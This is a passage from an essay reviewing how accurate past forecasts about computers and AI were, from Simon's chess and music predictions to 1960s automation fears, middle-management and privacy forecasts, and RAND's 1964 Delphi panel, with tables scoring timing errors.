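**Music.** Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had already produced a string quartet with the ILLIAC computer in Illinois, and Simon said that a competent judge found it interesting. In 1962 the composer Iannis Xenakis used an IBM computer to work out the notes of several pieces, and critics took him seriously. The forecast came true five years early if music composed by a person with a computer counts, but the date is unclear if the computer has to compose alone. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program for real Bach, but the piece was an imitation and the listeners were not critics.

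**Psychology.** The prediction that most psychological theories would be written as computer programs has not come true. Psychologists who study memory and reasoning borrowed many terms from computing in the 1960s and 1970s, and some write their theories as programs. Most theories of personality, development or social behaviour still aren't written that way.

Simon never took the predictions back. When a computer scientist at Buffalo e-mailed him in 1998 to ask for the source of the chess forecast, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998). That is hard to accept, because only the chess forecast had clearly come true by then, and all four had included the phrase "within ten years".

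### Any work a man can do

Simon's boldest prediction was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite a 1965 book for it, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced it to a 1960 essay, so its deadline was 1980.

Luke Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant machines as generally capable as people, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as work on rough ground or face to face with customers. This defence seems weak, because people would have a comparative advantage in the jobs where they were least far behind, even if machines were better at everything. Simon's economic argument explains why he expected people to stay in work, but it does not narrow his claim about what machines could do. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive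 Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, argues that the essay's predictions have held up remarkably well, but this judgement concerns its account of how people and machines would divide the work. The capability claim is still unfulfilled in December 2026, since no machine can do everything that a plumber or a nurse does.

In a 1964 *New Scientist* series, Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that improved with practice, forecast what computers would do by 1984. *The Promise of Technology*, a chapter from a book on the information age, repeats a summary of his forecasts: computers would learn, converse and translate, house our libraries and compose most of our music. The first was already true of his own program. Libraries moved online in the 2000s, about twenty years later than he forecast. People hear very little music composed by computers. The streaming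 service Deezer reported in late 2025 that about a third of the tracks uploaded each day were entirely AI-made, but that they drew only about 0.5 per cent of plays.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome and rule | Timing error (years) | Stretch ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: the five-minute game | 2000 | 2025, interrogator compares person and machine | 25 | 1.5 |
| Dostert, 1954: translation in several languages | 1959 | About 1977, routine use in limited fields | 18 | 4.6 |
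| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 1967 | 1997, match win over the champion | 30 | 4.0 |
| Same: important new theorem | 1967 | 2026, famous open problem | 59 | 6.9 |
| Same: music critics value | 1967 | 1962 with a human composer; otherwise unsettled | −5 or unsettled | 0.5 or unsettled |
| Same: psychology as programs | 1967 | Not by 2026 | At least 59 | At least 6.9 |
| Simon, 1960: any work a man can do | 1980 | Not by 2026 | At least 46 | At least 3.3 |
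| Samuel, 1964: computers that converse | 1984 | 2022, release of ChatGPT | 38 | 2.9 |
| Samuel, 1964: most of our music | 1984 | Not by 2026, by share of listening | At least 42 | At least 3.1 |

### How much over-promising was there?

A table like this supports the familiar story that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines in twenty years and always will. To check this, Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of the field, looked up many published forecasts in their original context, and asked himself what he would have believed at the time.

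He found that the optimism was real but mostly confined to the years from 1956 to 1973. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between roughly 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but it had not been by the 1990s.

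Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a prospect for the next few decades. The excitement of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's rules for one narrow job. A widely used collection of 65 forecasts is a poor sample of experts in general. It contains only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, and about 70 per cent of the collection comes from three groups of people, one of them a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s.

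Some of the evidence is also unreliable. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Some reporters were more skeptical. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers that a "colossal job" remained.

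The nearest thing to a fair sample of expert opinion is a 1972 survey in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build machines with adult human-level intelligence. Twenty-seven per cent said twenty years or less, 32 per cent said twenty to fifty, and 42 per cent said more than fifty. The last group was right, since nobody had built such a machine by 1992 and few people would say anyone had by 2022.

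Muehlhauser describes his own work as incomplete and unsystematic. It shows mainly that the bold forecasters were a minority, which doesn't make their forecasts any more accurate. He guesses that fifteen hours with optimists such as Simon and Minsky might have won him over, but that forty hours of serious study would have made him a sceptic. He admits that he can't set aside what he knows about the following fifty years.

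### The critics on the same scale

Hubert Dreyfus argued that people avoid endless searching because they notice things at the edge of attention, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity. He thought digital computers could do none of this, so he sorted tasks by whether a program could ever handle them.

| Task | Dreyfus's verdict, 1965 | What digital computers have done |
|---|---|---|
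| Checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable | Both; a program took the checkers world title in 1994 |
| Chess and go | Slightly programmable | Beat the chess champion in 1997 and a leading go player in 2016 |
| Proofs where no fixed procedure exists | Slightly programmable | Settled famous open problems in 2026 |
| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | No program possible | Rivalled people on standard image tests by about 2015 |
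| Translating ordinary language | No program possible | Useful unedited from about 2016 |
| Riddles | No program possible | Chatbots manage many of them |

Hubert Dreyfus's skepticism about thinking machines was more accurate in the short run than in the long run. In 1965 he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess and that progress had stalled. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, and that deadline passed without one. But Dreyfus's claim about amateur chess was soon out of date, because Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT beat him that same year. He was right for longer about pairing people with machines, which he thought would make a chess player formidable if the computer counted out the variations. Around 2005 such teams were still beating the best programs.

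Muehlhauser, who found the 1965 paper impressive, says Dreyfus was sloppy with words and that by "digital computer" he meant one running the rule-based programs of his day. Parts of the paper fit that reading, but Dreyfus also wrote that a digital computer "by definition" lacks tolerance for ambiguity, and he put his long-run hopes in "non-digital automata". A reader in 1965 would have concluded that no digital machine would ever translate well. Bar-Hillel was blunter, writing in 1960 that no imaginable program would let a computer work out that "pen" means an enclosure in "The box was in the pen". Any free translation service now translates that sentence correctly.

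Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, has the best record of anyone here. He said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating might need machines in which groups of parts work together and no single part does a simple job. Two years later he called simulated networks of nerve cells an important line of research with a long-range future, but expected nothing spectacular from them within a decade or two. Such networks produced their first spectacular results around 2012 and now run translation programs and chatbots. He was too cautious about the hardware, since these networks run on ordinary digital computers.

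At the same 1961 discussion, Minsky bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" American postal machines began reading handwritten addresses in bulk a few years before Pierce died in 2002, but nobody had done it on a 704.

### The machine, the date or the method

Simon was right that a digital computer could beat the world chess champion, but he was wrong about the method and therefore about the date. He and Newell expected programs to copy people, who they estimated look at fewer than a hundred positions before a move. A computer of 1967 could have managed that, but this selective search failed. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, far more than any computer of 1967 could have, however well programmed, so a computer victory had to wait for faster chips.

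Machine translation needed translated text as well as faster computers. The systems that finally worked learned from enormous numbers of sentences that people had already translated, and in 1954 almost none of that text existed in a form a computer could read. Even with a better grammar, machines would not have been able to translate by the date Dostert predicted. Dreyfus saw that the method was failing, but he made the opposite mistake to Simon's by taking this as proof that the machine could not do the job.

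## What did they expect computers to do to jobs, managers and privacy?

Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would soon be able to do any work a man could do, which raised the question of how people would earn a living. Some American experts expected mass unemployment, while others thought ordinary economic growth would create enough new work. The second group was largely right about employment, but nearly everyone in the debate expected output per worker to rise faster than it did.

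### The alarm

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that automatic machines would cause unemployment beside which the depression of the 1930s "will seem a pleasant joke". In the passage, quoted in a 2020 essay in The American Interest, he compared the automatic machine to a slave and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its economic conditions. He thought the new machines would need ten to twenty years to come into their own, barring a war, which meant between 1960 and 1970.

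Bellman (1964), in *On the Explosion of Automation*, made a broader forecast with no date. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, thought the best computers on sale were roughly at the stage of the DC-3 airliner of the 1930s, and that much better ones were already being designed. He expected computers to replace middle-class paper-shufflers, who believed that automation threatened only factory workers. He also said that longer-lasting light bulbs, razor blades and nylon stockings would need fewer people to make them. He described the overall trend as "an acceleration of acceleration". The paper does not contain a forecast often credited to him, that 2 per cent of the population would be able to make everything the country needed.

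That March the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Johnson a memorandum. Its roughly 35 signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the writer Michael Harrington. Only one, the consultant Louis Fein, gave computers as his field. They argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, was breaking the link between jobs and incomes, and they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. They expected productivity to rise faster "from now on", and private employment to grow little or not at all in the coming years if service industries automated too. They said that without policies like theirs the country faced "unprecedented economic and social disorder".

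### The calm

Simon's confidence that people would stay in work rested on comparative advantage. For example, a machine might process 100 invoices or give 5 haircuts in an hour, while a person manages 10 invoices or 2 haircuts. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 20 invoices for each haircut and the person gives up only 5, so it makes sense to leave the hairdressing to people. In his 1960 essay Simon expected the clerical departments of large companies to be more automated than most factories by 1985. Both he and Bellman expected displaced workers to move into face-to-face services, and their disagreement was more about how hard the move would be.

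Congress responded to the alarm by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Watson Jr. of IBM, who took no part in recommendations about computers because his company sold them. The commission rejected the idea that the country was close to a glut of productivity. Its members wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and they expected no sharp break in technical progress within ten years.

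The Commission based this on simple arithmetic. Unemployment stays level when output grows as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours. The members expected productivity to grow by about 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent, with hours falling slowly, so output had to grow by more than 4 per cent a year. They calculated in the same way that an extra 0.4 points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment rising between 1953 and 1960. They therefore blamed the high unemployment of those years on weak demand, which the government could correct by taxing less or spending more.

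The two sides proposed some of the same remedies. The Commission also wanted a guaranteed minimum income, as well as public jobs for people who could not find other work.

### What happened to work

The figures below come from the US government's household survey. "Clerical" includes typists, bookkeepers, bank tellers and similar workers. A new classification in the early 1980s moved cashiers out of the group, so clerical figures from before and after the change are only roughly comparable.

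| Year | People employed (millions) | Unemployment rate | Clerical workers (millions) | Clerical share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 65.8 | 5.5% | 9.8 | 15% |
| 1970 | 78.7 | 4.9% | 13.7 | 17% |
| 1980 | 99.3 | 7.1% | 18.1 | 18% |
| 1990 | 118.8 | 5.6% | 18.6 | 16% |
| 2000 | 136.9 | 4.0% | 18.7 | 14% |

Employment more than doubled in forty years, partly because the population grew and partly because the share of adults with a job rose from 56 to 64 per cent. Women accounted for most of that rise. More people found jobs than even the calm forecasters had expected to look for them. The Labor Department made four projections of the 1980 labour force between 1965 and 1976, and Fullerton (1982), in *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?*, found all four too low, mainly because they underestimated how many women would take paid work.

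| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1950: unemployment worse than in the 1930s | 1970 at the latest | Never above 7.1% in any month of the 1960s; 10.8% at its worst in 1982, against about 25% in 1933 |
| Triple Revolution, 1964: little growth in private jobs | "Coming years", taken here as five | About 9.5 million more private jobs by 1969 |
| Same: no substantial fall in Black unemployment | Same | 9.6% in 1964, 6.4% in 1969, for all non-white workers |
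| Commission, 1966: total employment up 33% from 1960 | 1975 | Up 31% |
| Same: 14.6 million clerical workers | 1975 | A little over 15 million |
| Same: productivity growth of about 2.8% a year | 1966–75 | Nearer 2% |

The Labor Department's Bureau of Labor Statistics made the employment forecasts in the table at the Commission's request, by extending past trends and then adjusting them by hand for known changes in technology. The percentages for total employment come from *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999), a review by one of the bureau's own officials. Over these fifteen years, extrapolation was more accurate than all the forecasts that tried to reason from new forces, although Bellman had called it meaningless because there were too many such forces.

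The Commission was partly lucky, though. It assumed an unemployment rate of 3 per cent in 1975, but the actual rate was 8.5 per cent, and output had grown by only about 3 per cent a year since 1965. On the Commission's own arithmetic, if productivity had really grown by 2.8 per cent a year with output growing that slowly, unemployment in 1975 would have been above 15 per cent, although faster productivity growth would probably have raised output too. Its members were also too confident about policy. According to The American Interest, Bell thought full employment was no problem for any government willing to use its fiscal powers. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, and governments could not easily reduce unemployment by spending more without making inflation worse.

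In June 1964 Oliver's newspaper article *Gloomy Reading on Automation* reported a Labor Department estimate that the country needed 3.75 million new jobs every year until 1970 to bring unemployment down to 4 per cent. Unemployment reached 4 per cent by the end of 1965, although employment grew by only about 1.7 million a year between 1964 and 1969. The estimate sounds much more alarming than the net increase because it counted gross job creation, including a new job for everyone displaced by automation.

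### Typists, tellers and farmers

A forecast can be accurate for total employment but wrong for particular jobs. Rosenthal found an average error of 21 per cent for the 76 occupations that he could check in the 1960–75 forecast, and 32 per cent for those with fewer than 50,000 workers. Eleven occupations shrank although the bureau had expected them to grow. In an earlier set of forecasts, the bureau expected farm jobs to fall by 18 per cent in the 1960s, but they fell by 40 per cent. The largest displacement of workers in the period therefore came more from tractors, harvesters and chemicals than from computers.

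The forecasts for office work had the same problem over a longer period. Clerical jobs grew faster than the bureau expected up to 1975, although firms were buying computers to save on clerks. Carey and Kasunic (1982), two of the bureau's economists, noted that there were many more jobs for cashiers and bank tellers in 1980 than projected, although a cashless society was supposedly approaching. The bureau then became more cautious, and in the mid-1980s it forecast that clerical jobs would grow by only 11 per cent by 1995 because of the spread of office computers. They grew by 21 per cent. Veneri (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections*, found that the bureau had correctly expected slow growth or decline in many of these occupations but had underestimated several large ones.

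Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*, found that employers cut their use of typists by more than the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected. The bureau was too optimistic about typists, the clerks whose work word processors most obviously replaced, even though the same set of forecasts was too pessimistic about clerks as a group.

RAND's 1964 panel expected office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce by the mid-1970s, and nothing like that happened. But clerical employment did stop growing around 1980, about when small computers began to reach ordinary offices, and its share of all jobs had fallen by almost a quarter by 2000. Bellman's warning to the white-collar middle class looks more accurate from 2000 than it did from 1975, though its timing can't be judged because he gave no date.

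Wiener's forecast also looks better when applied to pay. Comparative advantage implies that people will still have work, but not that the work will pay well, and Wiener's point about slave labour concerned the terms on which people would work. Average hourly pay for ordinary American workers, adjusted for consumer prices, was slightly lower in 2000 than in 1973. Economists attribute this to several causes besides computers, including weaker unions and foreign competition, so it is only modest support for him. The Triple Revolution memorandum was also partly right. It said the official unemployment rate missed people who had given up looking for work, and the share of men aged 25 to 54 neither working nor looking rose from 3 per cent in 1960 to 8 per cent in 2000.

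### Both sides expected too much speed

The memorandum relied on data from 1961 to 1963, when output per hour grew by more than 3.5 per cent a year, well above the long-run average. Its signers took this for the first visible sign of cybernation. Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, repeated the argument, contrasting growth of 3.6 per cent a year from 1960 to 1963 with 2 per cent from 1909 to 1947. But the American economy was in recession from April 1960 to February 1961. Firms usually keep more staff than they need in a recession, so output per hour jumps when orders return. Harrington measured from a low point and treated the recovery as a trend.

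If output per hour had kept growing at 3.6 per cent a year, an hour's work in 2000 would have produced 3.7 times as much as in 1963, but it produced only about twice as much. Growth slowed sharply after 1973 and did not recover until the second half of the 1990s, long after computers had spread through business.

Simon, on the other side of the debate, made much the same mistake. *Automation Anxiety* (2013), an essay on the history of these fears, quotes a review of his book *The Shape of Automation* by the economist Robert Heilbroner, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum. Simon expected the average family to have an income of $28,000, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. Heilbroner scoffed at this, extending the same 3 per cent growth rate to get $224,000 a century later. He doubted that people could want so much and suspected that demand would hit a ceiling well before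 then, but he did not question whether incomes would grow that fast. The average in 2000 was about $12,000 to $14,000 in 1966 dollars, depending on the price index, or about half what Simon forecast. His figure is worth well over $250,000 in today's money, and the average family still has only about half that.

Other optimists made bolder forecasts. The main scenario in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute and his colleague Anthony Wiener, had Americans working about two-thirds as many hours in 2000 as in 1965. Hours actually fell by less than a tenth. John Diebold, the consultant who popularised the word "automation", regularly complained that the pessimists argued from anecdotes, but he expected videophones to be common by 1969, according to The American Interest.

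Both sides made this assumption because they judged what would soon happen across the economy by what a machine could do in one place. Harrington's best example was that ten men in 1964 could make as many car engine blocks as 400 had made ten years earlier. But making engine blocks is only one step in making a car, and the American car industry employed about 200,000 more people in 1973 than in 1964.

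### Fewer managers, more power at the top

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, two business-school professors, made the best-known forecast about managers. In "Management in the 1980's", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958, they gave the name "information technology" to the combination of fast computers, mathematical methods of decision-making and programs that imitate thinking. They expected large companies to return decisions to top management, where a small group would do most of the planning and inventing. Many middle-management jobs would disappear, and most of the managers who remained would do more routine work for less status and pay.

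They reasoned that middle managers mostly pass information between the top and bottom of a company, so a computer that carries the information makes them unnecessary. Simon was more cautious and thought that computers would take over routine decisions but that companies would still be hierarchies.

*Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* (Zannetos and Sertel, 1970) surveyed the literature and found researchers already divided on whether computers centralised companies. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) collected sixteen studies, of which seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine to more.

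Whisler's interviews at 19 insurance companies supported the forecast he had made with Leavitt, finding fewer levels of management and more decisions made at the top. A later study of the whole US economy from 1975 to 1985 found that industries which invested more in computers employed fewer managers, though the effect could take up to five years to appear. Other evidence contradicted the forecast. A shoe manufacturer cut its clerical staff by 17 per cent after computerising but increased its managerial staff by more than 22 per cent, and a study of 254 city, county and state governments found that automation added levels of management.

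Pinsonneault and Kraemer considered the evidence that computers increased the number of managers somewhat stronger, because those studies were more systematic and covered more kinds of organisation, but they declined to draw a firm conclusion. Only one of the seven studies pointing to fewer managers defined "middle manager".

They explained the disagreement by who controlled the computers. Top managers who control computing tend to use it to replace the people below them, partly to save money and partly because middle managers can withhold or slant information. Middle managers who control it use it to automate their own dull tasks, and then find more important things to do. The effect is strongest when the same managers also control other decisions. This account fits a study of 110 New Jersey manufacturers, in which decisions tended to be made locally when the computers were at the plant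 and centrally when they were at a distant head office.

This explanation is sensible, but Pinsonneault and Kraemer's own test of it is weak. They chose a gas company that was already highly centralised, where their theory predicted cuts, and it did cut managers. But the government had deregulated the industry in 1986, competitors had moved in and profits had fallen, so the company had good reason to cut managers even without computers.

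The dates of the studies probably matter as much as who controlled the machines. All four studies that directly counted more managers or more levels of management appeared between 1964 and 1977, when computers mostly did clerks' work. Two of the four that directly found fewer appeared in 1986 and 1988. Leavitt and Whisler were forecasting the 1980s, so the early studies tested their forecast before it was due.

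Counts of managers do not settle the matter either. Rosenthal's figures fit the forecast for 1980 to 1990, when managerial jobs grew by 12 per cent and total employment by 20 per cent, but not for 1984 to 1995, when managerial jobs grew by 33 per cent and total employment by 22 per cent. Changes in how the government classified occupations probably explain part of the contradiction, and neither set of figures separates middle managers from other managers.

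Large companies are a better test, since Leavitt and Whisler were writing about them. *Middle Management Downsizing*, a 1997 paper, reports that nearly all of the thousand largest American firms claimed to have cut staff since the early 1980s. So the forecast has some support for big companies in the right decade, though it is unclear whether computers or competition caused the cuts. The forecast of centralisation has less support. A 1981 study of eight organisations in five countries found that computer systems mostly reinforced the existing distribution of power. Leavitt and Whisler were also thinking of mainframes, whereas a department head with a personal computer no longer had to ask headquarters for the figures.

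In *Slimming Management's Midriff*, the management writer Peter Drucker recalled the old *Harvard Business Review* prediction that middle management was obsolete. He said it had been "exploding", growing in many companies three or four times faster than sales. By 1988 he was forecasting that the number of American middle managers would fall by more than 60 per cent, within a decade according to Pinsonneault and Kraemer. The number of managers in the United States rose by about a third in those ten years.

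### The data centre that nobody built

In 1965 a committee of economists under Richard Ruggles of Yale proposed that the US government combine its statistical records in a Federal Data Center. Researchers wanted to link records on the same people and firms held by separate agencies, such as the Census Bureau and the tax authorities. The press and Congress expected a machine that would hold a file on every American.

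In July 1966 a House subcommittee under Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on a proposed national data centre. The most accurate warning came from Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND. He said the danger to privacy would exist even without a single centre, because agencies and companies would build separate systems for their own reasons and then connect them, just as short local railways had grown into a national network without anyone planning one. Congress never approved the data centre.

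In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), Alan Westin, a law professor at Columbia University, defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. He warned that computers would remove an old protection, the prohibitive cost of collecting and combining scattered paper records.

Unusually for a forecaster, Westin then checked his predictions. He and Michael Baker led a study for the National Academy of Sciences that visited 55 organisations with large computer systems. In 1972 they reported that computers had not yet led these organisations to collect more intrusive information about people. Most had moved their paper files onto computers and kept their old rules. Westin and Baker still wanted new laws, because they expected the technology to become cheaper and more capable.

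Congress passed a law regulating credit reports in 1970 and, after the Watergate scandal, the Privacy Act in 1974. The Privacy Act bars federal agencies from keeping secret systems of records on people, lets people see and correct their files, and limits what agencies may pass on, with a broad exception for "routine use". It does not cover private companies.

Baran's forecast came true for both government and private firms. In 1977 federal officials began comparing welfare rolls with government payrolls by computer to find people who were wrongly collecting both, and this kind of matching soon became common. Private firms went much further. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission reported that one data broker, a company that sells information about people, held about 3,000 categories of data on nearly every American consumer.

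### Can a warning that led to a law be wrong?

The government never built its central file, in large part because of the privacy warnings, so it seems wrong to count those warnings as failed forecasts. But if every unfulfilled warning counted as a success, no pessimistic forecast could ever be judged wrong.

The warning was that organisations would assemble detailed files on everyone if nobody restricted these systems, so it can be tested only where Congress did not restrict them. American law left most private data collection alone, and there the files appeared, although it took decades. That is good evidence for Westin's reasoning, but weaker evidence for the view that the data centre itself was the threat. Sweden, which passed a national data law in 1973, has for decades let researchers link official records on income, schooling and health through each person's identity number, much as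 Ruggles wanted, without becoming the police state that the American critics feared.

The forecasts about jobs do worse on the same test. The Triple Revolution memorandum predicted disorder if the country did not adopt policies such as a guaranteed income. The country did not adopt one, so the forecast can be judged. Riots broke out in American cities from 1964 to 1968, but unemployment was falling, so the disorder did not come from the mass joblessness the memorandum described.

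Wiener's warnings may have made employers and governments more careful, but the measures that followed were too small to have prevented unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. He alerted Reuther in 1949, and in the 1954 edition of his book he wrote that managers he had since met were taking the social dangers seriously. The main federal retraining programme, which began in 1962, enrolled roughly two million people in about a decade, while total employment grew by more than fifteen million. The tax cut that did most to lower unemployment became law in February 1964, a month before the memorandum, and its supporters were mainly trying to correct weak demand.

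## How did expert panels and long lists of forecasts score?

The Triple Revolution memorandum gave almost no dates for the changes it warned of. In the same year, a panel of automation experts recruited by RAND dated nearly all its forecasts, including the displacement of a quarter of the workforce by 1975. Long lists of dated forecasts are better evidence than famous remarks, because the forecasters chose the items in advance and nobody could drop the failures afterwards. The two best-known lists are RAND's, from 1964, and the hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected by 2000. RAND's computing forecasts typically came true about twenty years late, if at all, whereas about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's came true in time. Much of the difference comes from the deadlines, since RAND's panel usually named a year in the 1970s, while Kahn and Wiener gave every item 33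 years.

### Four rounds of questions

Theodore Gordon, a consultant, and Olaf Helmer, who had helped to devise the Delphi method, organised the RAND study in 1963 and 1964 and described it in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average fewer than fifteen people per panel filled in each one.

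In the first questionnaire, the organisers asked the panellists to suggest developments. In the second, they asked how likely each development was to happen in each of several periods, and worked out the year by which each panellist thought it had an even chance of happening. In the later rounds, they also asked anyone who disagreed with the majority to explain why.

The automation panel's final list had 25 developments. The panel expected computers to track all aircraft by 1974, offices to be automated by 1975, and machines to be making management decisions in industry and national planning by 1979. It also expected a machine to score above 150 on standard IQ tests by 1990, a direct link between brain and computer to extend human intelligence by 2010, and international agreements to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living by 2024.

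The panel put centralised wiretapping last on its list, no earlier than 2024. This time its forecast was too late. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency had been collecting phone records in bulk and tapping internet cables since the early 2000s.

Almost all the panellists thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, while the rest thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. They considered retraining the remedy most likely to be adopted, and rated laws protecting household and service jobs from automation as ineffective and undesirable. Gordon and Helmer disagreed, suggesting in their commentary that services might need such protection. The majority was right that there would be no upheaval, but probably for the wrong reason, since unemployment fell in the 1960s mainly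 because demand grew.

### How late were they?

The forecasts Gordon and Helmer collected are harder to score than those of IBM's panel, for which Wylie reported explicit thresholds such as 1 per cent of supermarkets. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for something bound to happen gradually.

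The table covers the eleven items about computing or automatic control whose median year is known to within two years. Gordon and Helmer listed the items in order of their medians, so those between office automation (1975) and management decisions (1979) have medians in that range, and the table uses 1977 for them. The table leaves out simple teaching machines because computers overtook them before they had spread. Each outcome date is when the event became ordinary practice, not when someone first tried it, and several of these dates are approximate.

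| Forecast | Median year | Outcome and rule | Timing error (years) | Stretch ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tracking of all aircraft | 1974 | 1975, all mainland US en-route control centres | 1 | 1.1 |
| Direct links from stores to banks | 1974 | About 1990, usual in large US stores | 16 | 2.6 |
| Office automation displaces 25% of workforce | 1975 | Not by 2026 | At least 51 | At least 5.6 |
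| Widespread sophisticated teaching machines | 1977 | About 1991, half of US pupils use a computer at school | 14 | 2.1 |
| Automatic libraries that find and copy texts | 1977 | About 2000, journals online | 23 | 2.8 |
| Automated search of legal information | 1977 | About 1980, usual in large US law firms | 3 | 1.2 |
| Translator with correct grammar | 1977 | 2016, neural translation online | 39 | 4.0 |
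| Automated rapid transit | 1977 | 1976, new US lines under automatic control | −1 | 0.9 |
| Widespread automatic management decisions | 1979 | Not by 2026, for national planning | At least 47 | At least 4.1 |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | About 2025, chatbots | 35 | 2.3 |
| Brain link that extends intelligence | 2010 | Not by 2026 | At least 16 | At least 1.3 |

The eight events that have happened have a median timing error of 15 years and a median stretch ratio of 2.2. These figures leave out the three events that haven't happened, which include the two worst forecasts on the list. With all eleven included, the median error is between 16 and 23 years, depending on when the brain link arrives, if it does, and the median ratio is between 2.3 and 2.6. The average error rises from 16 years for the eight to at least 22 for all eleven.

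Some of these dates are open to dispute. A savings bank in Nebraska put terminals in supermarkets in January 1974, so a scorer who accepts a first working example could count the forecast of links between stores and banks as exactly right. That one change would lower the median error of the eight realised items from 15 years to 8.5. The median for all eleven would stay between 16 and 23 years, which is another good reason to keep the unrealised items in the list.

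An unsigned table that gives outcome dates for nine of RAND's computing forecasts puts the median error at 17 years and the median ratio at about 2.1. These figures are close to the ones above, but the table gives no rules for choosing the dates. It dates the store links to 1985 and translators to 2015, 43 years after the date forecast by RAND's science panel. But the panel forecast only "automated language translators" and did not mention grammar. The US Air Force had a machine translator in routine use in 1970, so on that wording the event came two years before the forecast date of 1972.

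The office forecast is the hardest to interpret. Its full wording was "automation of office work and services leading to displacement of 25%" of the current workforce. A quarter of all American workers in 1964 was about 17 million people, but the country had only about 11 million clerks. The panellists may have meant a quarter of office workers, or they may have counted many service jobs as well. Clerical employment grew until about 1980, so the forecast was wrong on any of these readings.

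### More sure than they should have been

A panel can be late without being overconfident if its members say that their dates are very uncertain. To allow a check of this, Gordon and Helmer asked three of the panels for the year by which each event had an even chance of having happened and the year by which it had a 90 per cent chance. Among events expected by 2000, the 90 per cent date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance date. Someone who gave an event an even chance within ten years would typically give it a 90 per cent chance within eighteen.

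If the panellists had judged their uncertainty well, about nine of the ten events in the table that were due by 1990 would have a stretch ratio of 1.8 or less, but only three do. The 1.8 is a typical figure, not each event's own, but that can't explain seven misses instead of one. The panellists got the dates wrong and also underestimated how far off they might be.

The extra rounds probably made this worse. Over the whole study, repeating a question shrank the middle half of the answers to about five-eighths of its original width, although the automation panel converged less than the others. In the third round, the automation panel's median for the IQ machine was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the fourth round, the median was 1990 and the middle half ran only from 1984 to 2000. Chatbots probably reached this standard around 2025, though test publishers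 don't set norms for machines and the exact year is a matter of judgement. The panel therefore moved further from the right answer as its forecasts converged in the last round.

Helmer used this same item to advertise the method. In *Analysis of the Future* (1967), he reported that the procedure had moved the median to a much earlier date, presumably because some panellists had made convincing arguments. But according to the 1964 report, the organisers had also changed the question. They first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". They then replaced this with the IQ test, so much of the change probably came from asking an easier question.

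The population panel forecast 5.1 billion people in 2000, but the true number was 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer remarked that the panel's forecasts were well below an extrapolation of past growth. Growth of 2 per cent a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, would have produced about 6.5 billion, so a simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than the experts.

Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short look back published by RAND, judges the study more favorably. Bauman counts automatic translators among the many forecasts that came true, and notes that robots have eliminated some jobs. Both points are fair, but Bauman mostly ignores the dates. A translator with correct grammar arrived almost forty years late, and "some jobs" is much less than a quarter of the workforce.

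### A hundred innovations by 2000

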